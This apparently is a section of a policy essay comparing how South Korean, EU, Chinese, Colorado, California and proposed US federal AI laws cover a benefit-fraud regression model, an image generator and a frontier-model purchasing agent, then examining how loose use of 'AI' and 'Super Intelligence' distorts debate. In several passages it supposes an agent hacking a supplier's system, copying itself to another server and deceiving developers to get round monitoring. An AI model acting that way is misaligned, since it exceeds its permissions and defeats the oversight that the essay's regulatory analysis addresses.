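This section applies each law to the same three systems to show what the law covers. The first uses logistic regression, the method behind Dana's loan score, to estimate the probability that a benefit claim is fraudulent. A caseworker at the benefit office looks at every claim that scores above a cut-off and decides whether to stop the payment. The second is a website where anyone can type a description and get an image. The third is a *frontier model*, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, which a firm runs as an agent to buy supplies and answer emails. The model's developer earns billions of dollars a year and used 2 × 10^26 calculations to train it.

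### South Korea's three tracks

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It defines an AI system as one that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions "for a given objective", according to *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Most systems that meet this definition carry no duties, because the Act imposes them only on systems in at least one of three overlapping categories.

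| Track | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High-impact AI | Systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights, in a listed field such as health care, hiring, lending or public bodies' decisions on eligibility | Advance notice, a risk management plan, explanations, user protection, human oversight, records |
| Generative AI | Systems that produce text, sound, images or video by imitating the structure and characteristics of input data | Advance notice, labels on output, clear disclosure of deepfakes |
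| High-performance AI | Systems trained with at least 10^26 operations that also use state-of-the-art technology and could have widespread, serious effects | Risk management over the system's whole life, incident monitoring, reports to the science ministry |

The penalties are small. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act* explains that fines are capped at 30 million won (about $21,000) and apply to three violations: failing to give the required notices, disobeying the ministry's orders, and failing to appoint a local representative where a foreign company needs one. A company with a poor risk management plan would therefore be fined only if it ignored an order from the ministry. The US International Trade Administration reports that the ministry is holding off on investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm such as loss of life.

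**The fraud model** appears at first to be high-impact AI. The statute's list includes decisions by public institutions that affect the public, such as checking whether someone qualifies for a service, and it has no exception for simple statistics. The example is realistic, since South Korea already uses AI to detect welfare fraud, according to APC (2025), a network of digital rights organisations.

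But the ministry's guidelines add a second step. The lawyer Andrew Eichen explains that an operator whose system is in a listed field must then judge whether it could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. If a person with proper authority really reviews the output and makes the final decision, the guidelines generally treat the system as not high-impact. If the review is only a formality, the system is more likely to qualify. The fraud model's legal status therefore depends on how its caseworkers review the claims it flags. If they read the whole file and clear half of those claims, the model is probably not high-impact. If they stop 99 of every 100 flagged payments, the same model probably is.

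This is sensible to consider, but the law requires the assessment before the system goes into use, when this is hard for an operator to establish. An operator can ask the ministry, but its answer doesn't bind a court. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that when the law took effect, officials described high-impact AI as fully automated and said no service in the country yet qualified. That category is much narrower than the statute's list suggests.

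Companies are still unsure how the rules apply. *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026), an article in the newspaper ETNews, reports that the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions by late September, including 212 about transparency and 117 about high-impact status. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the newspaper that people can reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant impact", and that binding legislation should settle it.

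The act also has a gap in whom it covers, which the lawyer Kang Ji-won described at a seminar reported in 김 (2026), *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, on the news site ZDNet Korea. The act places its duties on businesses that provide AI or AI-based services. A bank that builds its own model to screen loans uses the model internally and provides customers only with loans. It could argue that it is neither a developer nor a user of AI in the legal sense, and so need not tell applicants about the model. Kang did not claim that this reading is right, but said lawmakers should rule it out. A benefit office that builds its own fraud model could make the same argument.

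Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, traces part of the problem to the ministry's rulemaking, which turned an act that began as a way to protect "affected persons" into a regime that mainly protects "users", including the businesses that buy AI. In the benefit example, the user is the office, and the claimant who loses a payment is an affected person with less protection than the office that stopped it.

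The rules for **the image generator** are much simpler. The website's operator has to tell visitors in advance that it uses AI, and label the pictures. Eichen reports that a watermark or metadata is enough for ordinary images if the operator also gives one notice that people can read, while realistic fakes always need a notice people can perceive. These duties fall on the company that offers the service, not on the model's developer. A lawyer quoted by ETNews thinks this is backwards, because the developer usually has the technical means to embed an invisible mark. One pending bill would require developers to add the machine-readable mark and service companies to add the visible one, according to 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*.

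**The agent** may fall under all three tracks. It writes text, so the generative rules apply if the firm offers it as a service. If the firm used it to screen job applicants, it could count as high-impact. Whether the third track applies depends on the underlying model.

### Does the third track catch any model?

Engineers estimate a language model's training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) it uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by 6. By this estimate, training a model that uses 1 trillion parameters per token on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^26 operations.

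In September 2025 the government said that no model in the world met the compute standard but that it expected some to meet it soon, according to The Asia Business Daily. In January 2026 it still believed that no model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. However, the research group Epoch AI had estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, five times the threshold.

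Both could be right, because a system must meet all three conditions, as 김 (2026) points out in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, and not just the compute threshold. Compute can be calculated if the developer discloses its figures, but in practice the ministry has to judge whether a system is "state-of-the-art" and whether its effects are "widespread and significant". The government's January position is also nearly a year old, and developers have released much stronger models since. The test agent clearly meets the first condition, and a leading model that can find flaws in other people's computer systems would very likely meet the other two. However, South Korea has not publicly applied the track to a named model.

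If the ministry did apply it, the company that trained the model would have substantial duties. Eichen lists a risk assessment by a team independent of the business side, quarterly updates to the list of risks, and a report within 24 hours of learning about a safety incident, with further reports after seven and 15 days. Loss of control is one of the guidelines' examples of an incident. Another company can become responsible for these duties by changing the model heavily, for instance by retraining a third or more of its adjustable numbers.

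None of the tracks deals specifically with agents. Jeong Jun-hwa, of the National Assembly's research service, told the same seminar as Kang that when an AI system acts by itself, the act does too little to divide responsibility between developers and operators or to compensate victims. Jeong wants lawmakers to specify which tasks a person must approve before the system carries them out. A bill from June 2026 would require operators to set an agent's permissions in advance. It is one of nine amendments that assembly members introduced in about six weeks that summer.

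### The European Union's layers

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by use and has separate rules for models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison of Key Aspects of the South Korea AI Framework Act* (2025) lists the EU Act's four levels for systems: prohibited practices, high-risk uses, uses that mainly need transparency, and everything else. South Korea's Act has no prohibited level.

High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring, and decisions by public authorities to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits. Providers of systems for these uses must have a risk management system, suitable data, technical documents and logs, and must design the systems so that people can oversee them. Public bodies that use them must also assess their effect on fundamental rights. Transparency duties apply to chatbots and synthetic content, whatever the use.

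The model layer covers *general-purpose AI models*. Their developers must keep technical documents, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Korean figure, the law presumes that the model poses a *systemic risk*, though the developer can try to rebut this. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

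The EU's duties for systemic-risk AI models began in August 2025, five months before the Korean act took effect, though Korean officials called their own safety duties for frontier AI a world first. Jie contrasts Korea's technical threshold with a European approach based on applications, but the EU's law also includes these duties for models.

The dates for the high-risk rules have changed. In November 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed delaying the rules by up to 16 months, as Park recounts. The resulting Digital Omnibus on AI amended the act in 2026, according to the law firm White & Case.

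| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The definition of an AI system and the prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, and the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks from generators that were already on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, such as benefits and hiring |
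| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into products that already need safety checks |

The rules for the image generator and the frontier model therefore already apply. The high-risk rules for the fraud model, the only one of the three that can stop somebody's income, will not apply for another year, although data protection law already limits fully automated decisions about people. Fines for breaking most of the AI rules can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined €300 million, compared with about $21,000 in Korea.

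An image generator can also be a general-purpose model. Under the Commission's working test, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text. The agent has no category of its own. Its model belongs in the systemic-risk layer, at 20 times that layer's threshold, but the agent becomes high-risk only if the firm uses it for a listed purpose, and buying supplies isn't listed.

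### What counts as an AI system in Europe

All the rules for systems depend on a definition that closely follows the OECD's. The key word is "infers". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system*, issued in July 2025, explain which systems infer in the required sense. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final answer.

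Paragraphs 40 to 51 describe what is left out:

- **Fixed rules.** Software that only carries out operations under rules written by people, such as a database filter that finds last month's customers.
- **Aids to mathematical optimisation.** One example is a learned shortcut that speeds up a weather simulation, and another helps a satellite share out bandwidth. This paragraph mentions linear and logistic regression.
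- **Descriptive statistics.** A dashboard that charts sales by region without recommending anything.
- **Classical heuristics.** The example is a chess program that searches ahead and scores positions by a formula, without having learned from data.
- **Simple prediction systems.** Programs that, for instance, forecast tomorrow's temperature as last week's average.

On this account, Deep Blue would probably fall outside European law's definition of an "AI system", although the OECD uses Deep Blue to explain what AI is. The averaging in Robodebt, the largest automated injustice described so far, would also fall outside the definition because it followed fixed rules.

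Yet the guidelines also count *expert systems* as AI. In these systems, people write down specialists' knowledge and the software draws conclusions from it. An early program for medical diagnosis qualifies, even though it learned nothing from data. An expert system is supposed to reason, unlike software that only executes rules. Suppose one benefit program refuses any claim with savings above 10,000. Another holds 400 rules from experienced caseworkers and chains them together: this person is a carer, carers are exempt from the work test, so the missing job search doesn't matter. The second looks more like an expert system. But every conclusion it reaches still follows from rules that people wrote, and nobody can say how many rules or steps it takes for execution to become reasoning. The guidelines are also inconsistent, because a later paragraph mentions "certain non-AI medical device expert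 systems".

Logistic regression is a harder case, and a more important one because public bodies and lenders use it widely. Under paragraph 42, the definition excludes systems used to improve optimisation, or to speed up and approximate established methods "such as linear or logistic regression methods". The stated reason is that such models can infer but don't go beyond basic data processing, which many years of established use may indicate. A benefit office that uses logistic regression to detect fraud might therefore conclude that its model isn't AI.

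The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, rejects that conclusion in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025). It published its objection in February 2025, when the first version of the guidelines came out, but the passages it criticises are still in the July text. It mainly argues that the guidelines mention regression only as an example of a method, in a paragraph about tools that make an optimisation run better. Paragraph 45 then distinguishes tuning a system's computing performance from adjusting the model it uses to make decisions. A regression that helps decide who gets a benefit falls into the second category, and the act lists benefit decisions as high-risk.

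ICCL also objects to the guidelines' reasons for excluding some systems. The act's preamble treats inference as going beyond basic data processing because it enables "learning, reasoning or modelling", and fitting a regression to past cases involves modelling. Whether a technique infers doesn't depend on how long people have used it. The guidelines also exclude a simple prediction system "due to its performance", while admitting that it may technically use machine learning.

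ICCL's argument is stronger for the fraud model. The office uses the model to score people, not to speed up a calculation. The exclusion for simple predictions also fits poorly, because all its examples are averages or similar baselines. An average would give every claimant the same 2% chance of fraud, so it could not show whom to investigate. Elsewhere, the guidelines list fraud detection systems trained on labelled transactions as AI, with no exception for regression.

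The office's lawyers could still argue that the sentence about models that "do not transcend" basic processing can be read as a remark about regression in general, and a court might give weight to the Commission's view of its own subject. The uncertainty also creates a bad incentive, because some offices would choose a simple formula to avoid documentation, oversight and an assessment of rights if the law allowed it.

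The model remains high-risk even if its purpose is to detect fraud. The act exempts financial fraud detection from its entry on credit scoring, but its separate entry on benefits has no such exemption. The act also makes an exception for systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but this excludes systems that profile individuals, and estimating how likely a named person is to cheat is profiling.

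### China's separate rules

Park describes a set of Chinese rules for particular AI applications, issued by the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and other agencies. China has no single AI law with one list of risks.

| In force since | Subject | What companies must do, among other things |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2022 | Recommendation algorithms | Let users switch off personalised recommendations; register influential algorithms |
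| 10 January 2023 | Synthetic media, or "deep synthesis" | Label realistic fakes; get consent before editing a person's face or voice |
| 15 August 2023 | Generative AI services for the public | Use lawful training data; keep banned content out of the output; pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion |
| 1 September 2025 | Labels on synthetic content | Add a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata |

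Regulators added rules as new products appeared. The 2022 rules already treated content generation as one kind of algorithm, the 2023 rules on synthetic media came into force weeks after ChatGPT became famous, and the generative rules followed within months. This approach is fast and precise. For example, regulators can require recommenders to offer an off switch, which would make no sense for an image generator. But the rules overlap, so an app that makes talking portraits of celebrities and recommends them to users has to follow all four sets of rules.

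China's 2025 labelling rules extended the duties to platforms, including those that generate no content themselves. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and warn users about content that is or appears to be AI-generated. At the start of 2026, amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, a national statute, added a provision that supports AI research and calls for better ethical rules and risk monitoring. The internet regulator has also proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities, out of concern that users will become emotionally dependent on them. China is thus still writing a new rule for each new use. Chinese scholars drafted a general AI law in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted.

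This approach treats the test systems very differently. The image generator falls under three of the rules. The fraud model falls under none, because a benefit office that scores claims internally isn't offering an online service to the public. China's data protection law does, however, give people some rights against automated decisions. The agent is covered if its developer offers it to the Chinese public, since it generates text. A company that built the same agent only for its own use would fall outside the generative rules, however powerful the model, because none of the four rules has a compute threshold.

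### Colorado and California

American states have moved ahead of Congress in regulating AI. Park notes that in 2025 the Trump administration tried to bar them from doing so for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban from the bill that contained it. The Colorado and California legislatures have taken very different approaches.

Colorado's 2024 act applied to AI systems that made a *consequential decision*, or were a substantial factor in one, regardless of the technique or the size of the model. Consequential decisions included those about jobs, loans, housing, insurance, health care and essential government services. Developers and the businesses using these systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses also had to assess the system's effects, notify people and offer an appeal.

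The act never took effect in that form. The legislature first postponed it from February to 30 June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from January 2027. The new law still focuses on consequential decisions but relies mainly on notice, explanations of unfavourable decisions and human review.

The 2024 text exempted anti-fraud technology without facial recognition, unless the technology was a substantial factor in a consequential decision. A model whose flag stopped a payment would therefore lose the exemption, though one that only suggested which files to read first might keep it. As under the Korean guidelines, coverage depended on what people did with the model's score. But the duties fell on people and companies doing business in Colorado, so they applied more clearly to a contractor running the model than to a public office running its own.

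California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of *frontier models*, defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. This is essentially the Korean threshold without the two further conditions. Developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law protects employees who report safety concerns and sets penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

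Unlike most AI laws, SB 53 deals directly with some of the behaviour that people fear from goal-directed systems. Developers must report cases where a model deceives them to get round controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally, so the law can apply to a model that has not been released to the public.

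California's SB 53 and Colorado's law cover different kinds of AI system. SB 53 does not help a claimant who loses a benefit because of a regression model, while Colorado's law does not apply to an agent that escapes a test unless the agent also makes decisions such as whether to approve someone's mortgage. Image generators mostly fall outside both laws, although a separate California law on detection tools covers large ones.

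New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect next year, falls into the same category as California's law. According to 김's survey of frontier rules, the act requires companies to publish safety policies and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and the state has begun to register companies.

### Three proposals in Congress

As of early December 2026, members of Congress have put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, none of which is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, organise evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

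| Proposal | Distinctive feature |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards in its revised form |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model is released |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft, with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; power to require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

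All three proposals cover only advanced models, so they would leave regulation of the fraud model to the states, but they would affect the agent in different ways. Approval before release would come too late for incidents like Anthropic's October cases. Evaluators inside the company could notice such incidents earlier, though most of the SAFE AI draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

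The draft's liability rule comes closest of these laws to regulating unintended means. If the purchasing agent broke into a supplier's system to get a lower price, the supplier could claim against the model's developer, even though the firm running the agent had only asked for cheap paper. The outcome would depend largely on whose intentions count. The firm may have been willing to accept almost any means of getting a low price, while the developer had trained the model not to break into anything. A court would need a record of the instructions at each level to decide who, if anyone, intended the break-in.

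### Goals that no person set

A federal bill also needs a definition of AI, and the obvious one to borrow is in the U.S. Code. It covers machine-based systems that "can" produce predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of "human-defined objectives". If a system pursued a goal that no person had set, a defence lawyer might argue that it no longer met this definition.

The best answer to that is the word "can", which describes what the system is able to do. The purchasing agent can work toward objectives that people define. If it later starts copying itself to another server for an objective that nobody gave it, it still has that ability. On this reading, the definition excludes only a machine that could never work toward a human objective, and nobody has a commercial reason to build one.

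The other reading looks at the objective that the system is pursuing at the time. Under it, the three meanings of "its own ends" come apart:

- An agent that breaks into a system to get cheap paper is covered, because a person set the goal and only the means were unwanted.
- The program that learned to run to the right instead of reaching the coin is doubtful. People defined the score it trained on, but not the goal it acquired.
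- A system with a new goal, from neither its instructions nor its training, is not covered.

Legal duties would then lapse when a system escaped human control. Courts generally avoid readings that defeat a law's purpose, and the OECD's view that every objective traces back to a human would also keep such systems covered. Courts are therefore likely to adopt the capacity reading. But a company facing a large penalty would have a strong incentive to argue for the other reading, and Congress could settle the question by deleting two words from the law.

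The EU and California definitions refer to "explicit or implicit" objectives, and the Commission's guidelines add that implicit objectives may arise from training data or from the system's interaction with its environment. This wording easily covers a goal that nobody chose. South Korea's "given objective" is closer to the US federal wording, since it raises the question of who gave the objective.

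### The three systems under each law

The table assumes that a caseworker reviews the fraud model's flags, that the other two systems are available to the public in the place concerned, and that training the image generator took far fewer than 10^25 operations.

| Law | Benefit-fraud regression | Public image generator | Frontier model run as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In a listed field, but probably not high-impact if the review is real | Yes: notice and labels | Generative duties; high-performance duties if the ministry finds all three conditions met |
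| EU AI Act | Probably high-risk, from December 2027; the guidelines leave room for dispute | Yes: marks on output, and model duties if it counts as general-purpose | Yes: systemic-risk duties on the model; high-risk duties only for listed uses |
| China's four rules | No | Yes: labels, consent for faces and voices, content rules | Yes, as a generative service; no extra duties for its size |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Probably, if the score materially influences the decision and a covered business runs it | No, unless it feeds a consequential decision | Only when it influences a consequential decision |
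| California's SB 53 | No | No | Yes: published safety plan, model reports, incident reports |
| The three proposals in Congress | No | No, unless the final text counts it as an advanced model | Yes, if its model meets the final definition |

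## Does blurring the categories harm policy?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) compares the way people talk about AI to an imaginary world in which "vehicle" is the only word for bicycles, trucks, spacecraft and every other means of transport. People there argue furiously about whether vehicles are good for the environment, without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means trucks. After a breakthrough in rocketry, the news reports that vehicles have become faster, and customers ask their local dealers when the new models will arrive. Swindlers do well because buyers can't tell which claims to believe.

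Language Log's *"AI" == "vehicle"?* quotes a chapter that adds submarines and container ships to the list. It concludes that almost any statement about "vehicles" in that world would be true of only a small fraction of them.

The story is persuasive, but an invented world can't show that real debates go wrong in this way. The argument behind it has four premises:

1. The word "AI" covers systems with different risks.
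2. People slide from one sense of the word to another.
3. The slide causes errors that an observer can identify.
4. Clearer words would reduce those errors.

The first three are enough to show that blurring does harm. The fourth is needed to show that better vocabulary is the remedy.

### A broad word is not yet a mistake

The first premise is true. A credit score can disadvantage one group, an image generator can put a real person in a false scene, and an agent can spend money or break into a server.

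Many useful words cover things with different risks. "Medicine" covers both aspirin and chemotherapy, and doctors manage because they name the drug when it matters. Traffic law uses "vehicle" for both cars and trucks, then adds licence classes and weight limits where they need different rules.

Dahlgren, in *AI is not AI is not AI*, quotes the vehicle analogy with approval but defends the general term, because people need some word for machines that simulate intelligent behaviour and a long descriptor before "AI" is tiresome in conversation. Many systems also belong to several categories at once. Dahlgren's example is Claude, which is both a language model and a reinforcement learning agent. The vehicle analogy is weakest on this point, because a hotel chain can switch one language model from ranking job applicants to booking trips by giving it new instructions, and nobody can turn a bicycle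 into a rocket that way.

### Sliding between senses

Logicians call the shift in meaning in the second premise *equivocation*, where an argument uses one word in two senses and works only if nobody notices. For example, someone might say that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, so AI can tell which defendants will reoffend. Claude, a large language model, found the proof, but a court would get the prediction from a tool like COMPAS, and the proof did not make that tool more accurate.

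In *“AI” discourse as misinformation*, Kaiser looked for this kind of confusion in the American news media and found that journalists usually wrote "AI" rather than "generative AI" or "artificial general intelligence" from November 2020 to November 2023. Kaiser argues that decades of films have led readers to picture something close to AGI when they read about AI, even if the story is about a chatbot. The vague term also lets companies define AI to suit themselves. As a sign of the gap between this picture and reality, Kaiser notes that only 18% of Americans had used a model like ChatGPT at the time, while more than half were concerned about AI.

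Those two percentages are weak evidence of confusion. A person who has never used a chatbot may have good reason to worry about AI, for instance because a welfare office uses it to score their claims. The word counts show that journalists were vague, but they don't show whether readers misunderstood them.

*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, reports a 2018 survey that asked 2,000 American adults which technologies on a list used AI. Most people picked driverless cars, social robots and virtual assistants. Fewer than half picked Google Search, Google Translate or Netflix's recommendations, although all of these used machine learning. People associated AI more with machines that move or talk than with software that ranks and sorts. Chatbots were not yet common in 2018, so the proportions have probably changed.

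According to the risk researcher Malcolm Murray, the two sides in the argument over New York's RAISE Act, which regulates frontier models, were discussing different kinds of AI.

Suppose one speaker supports the bill because a powerful model might help somebody make a pathogen, and another opposes it because it would burden a small firm whose software sorts invoices. Both may be right about the system they have in mind. But the bill does not apply to the invoice firm, so they never discuss what they should be debating, whether frontier models are dangerous enough to justify the duties.

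This is one observer's account of one debate. Some people also talk past each other on purpose. A lobbyist who wants to defeat a bill may know which systems it covers and still talk about small firms instead. Clearer terms would not change the lobbyist's mind, but they might help the audience notice that the lobbyist has changed the subject.

### Two bills that mixed the kinds

Supporting the third premise requires examples of actual errors, and bills are a good place to look because their wording is public. Wang and colleagues describe two cases in which lawmakers failed to distinguish task-specific systems from general-purpose ones and erred in opposite directions.

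The first is New York's RAISE Act (Assembly bill A6453-B). It defines AI as a system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions", which describes a credit score well. But its provisions on the theft of model weights are clearly about generative systems. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights would get the result of an enormously expensive training run and could strip out the safeguards. Stealing the four numbers in the hardship lender's formula would gain a thief very little, since a statistician with similar records could work out something close to them.

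This mismatch seems to have done little harm, since it is hard to name anyone whom the untidy drafting would have wrongly burdened or left unprotected. In the version that the legislature passed in 2025, the duties depended on a second, narrower definition, that of a "frontier model", which required more than 10^26 training operations and over $100 million in computing costs. A credit-scoring system meets the broad definition but not the narrow one. A developer could perhaps have argued that generated text is not a prediction, recommendation or decision, but the OECD considers that it is.

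New Mexico's HB 60 had a more serious fault. Its definition mentioned "content", so it plainly included chatbots, but the bill required disclosure of the "sources or owners of the datasets" and of the "factors in the data" behind an output. The hardship lender could comply in two lines by stating that the data are its own repayment records and the factors are income, debts and time in the job. A chatbot's developer could not do the same, because the training text comes from a vast number of websites, often with unknown owners, and none of the model's billions of adjustable numbers stands for a factor such as income. The developer would have to publish something too general to be useful or admit that it could not comply.

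HB 60 never became law, so it harmed nobody. The criticism also applies to only half of the duty. Illustrators and newspapers want to know where a generative model's training data came from, and the EU now requires a summary. The other half, the demand for factors, doesn't work, but separating the two kinds of AI would not fully solve that problem. An applicant whose CV a chatbot has scored has as much reason to want an explanation as Dana, whom the lender's formula refused. Legislators would still have to decide what the employer must provide when nobody can list the factors.

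Narayanan and Kapoor's swindlers also have real counterparts. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission announced that two investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, would pay a total of $400,000 in penalties for false claims about their use of AI. The commission could penalize them without sorting AI into kinds, because misleading investors was already illegal.

### "Super Intelligence"

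The most far-reaching case of blurring is the US government's policy of calling AI "Super Intelligence". President Trump said in July 2025 that he disliked the name "artificial intelligence" because the technology was "not artificial, it's genius" (Hendrix, 2026, *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*). On 22 September 2026 he told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would use the new name from then on. A State Department official then instructed diplomats to change every reference in their documents and positions.

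A week after the speech, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence*. It directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in letters, websites, reports and policy documents, and not to "acknowledge" the old term where the policy applies. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the only consultation the order cites is a poll of Trump's followers on social media. Of more than 50,000 votes, 65% were for "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

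The administration argued in the order, which Giella quotes, that government language should reflect the technology's "transformative capabilities" and the opportunities it creates. It added that today's frontier systems do much more than imitate or automate separate parts of human intelligence. According to Stanciuc, the White House also objected in a fact sheet that the old name implies tools that merely copy human thinking.

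These reasons are about the most advanced systems, but the order applies the new name to everything in the existing statutory definition of AI. The hardship lender's credit-scoring system therefore counts as Super Intelligence, because it is a machine-based system that makes predictions for an objective that people set.

The order does not change what any law covers. Existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants stay as they are until somebody amends them, according to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. But the order told the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to propose a legal definition of Super Intelligence and consider changes to the statutory definition of AI. Stanciuc gives the deadline as 60 days, which ended on 28 November.

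It is unclear whether Kratsios met it. On 6 December, Giella still defined Super Intelligence using the old statutory wording. The order calls for submission to the government, not publication, so an unpublished draft may exist.

Other politicians have rejected the new usage. On 30 September California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. The governor's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) describes the order as "declaring the obvious". In a post on 1 December, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that from next year Congress would reserve "SI" for frontier language models that had reached superintelligence or come close to it.

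Roll Call reported on 23 September, the day after Trump's speech at the UN, that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives the term a third meaning. The ban would cover any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, could easily be modified to do so, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching people across a broad range of tasks is much closer to most definitions of AGI than to what researchers mean by superintelligence. Anyone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years.

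| Who uses the term | What it covers | A credit score? | The strongest models of late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14434 | Everything in the statutory definition of AI | Yes | Yes |
| Representative Lieu | Frontier language models at or near superintelligence | No | Depends on what counts as "close" |
| Sanders and Casar | Systems that match people at a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity | No | Depends on what counts as "broad" |
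| Hendrycks and colleagues | Systems that greatly exceed people in virtually all domains | No | No |

Giella reports that federal agencies have mostly complied but mix the terms. A State Department page calls Pax Silica, a programme to secure supply chains for AI, the department's "flagship effort on Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Department of Energy announced awards to advance Super Intelligence for science, and half of the 12 Office of Science projects on the list have "AI" in their names.

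The companies that sell AI have been more enthusiastic about the term "super intelligence". Hendrix reports that Elon Musk promised to rename SpaceX's AI division SpaceXSI and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used the term on a call with investors. But some experts call it more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

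An exchange on 13 November shows how little the new word helps. All flights in the United States had stopped after a reported telecommunications failure, and a journalist asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, whether an AI error might be the cause. Mullin answered that "we call it 'SI' around here" and that nobody could rule anything out. The journalist might have meant a faulty scheduling model, an agent that changed network settings, or an attack by criminals using AI. Neither "AI" nor "SI" distinguishes between these possibilities, and Mullin used part of his answer to correct the term when he could have distinguished between them himself.

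The harm so far seems to be wasted effort and some confusion. Nobody has yet pointed to a benefit wrongly stopped or a dangerous model wrongly released because of the new name. Greater harm could come in two ways.

If Congress replaced the old definition with one that covered only frontier systems, other laws that rely on the old definition could stop applying to ordinary predictive models. Wiley's lawyers name the laws on federal AI research and standards as likely candidates for amendment. They also warn that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes. A contractor in California might then have to use different terms for the same fraud model when describing it to the state and federal governments.

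The other problem is that officials lose a useful word. An official who wants to warn the public about machines far beyond human ability now has to use a name that also covers spam filters. The official can explain the difference, but a headline about the "dangers of Super Intelligence" has no room for the explanation.

### Does talk of AGI distract from present harms?

Some critics argue more specifically that talk of future machines distracts from the harm existing ones do. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, an American policy research organisation, said that AI companies make the industry's present direction look inevitable by repeatedly announcing that AGI is close. It said this gives governments an "excuse to sit on their hands" while today's systems affect people's lives. AGI also becomes a reason to postpone other goals, according to AI Now. It cited Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google,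 who dismissed worries about data centres' effect on the climate, reasoning that people are not organised to solve climate change anyway and that AGI is the better bet.

AI Now thinks that warnings of catastrophe, much like promises of abundance, make flawed systems look all-powerful and encourage a race with China. Both also reduce the debate to whether development should speed up or slow down, which leaves out people whose benefit claims a model has flagged. AI Now cites a precedent from the 1980s, when the Reagan administration, partly out of fear of Japan, spent a billion dollars of public money on a programme to produce general advances in AI. The programme failed to meet its own aims.

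The charge contains at least two claims. One is that talk of AGI serves the industry, which may be true even if the talk is accurate, since a company can profit from a correct prediction. The other is that such talk makes people care less about present harms, a claim researchers can test.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (*PNAS*, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings about existential risk make people less concerned about AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Each participant read one kind of news headline, which presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival, dealt with present problems such as bias or misinformation, or described AI's benefits. Participants then reported how concerned they were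 about various risks.

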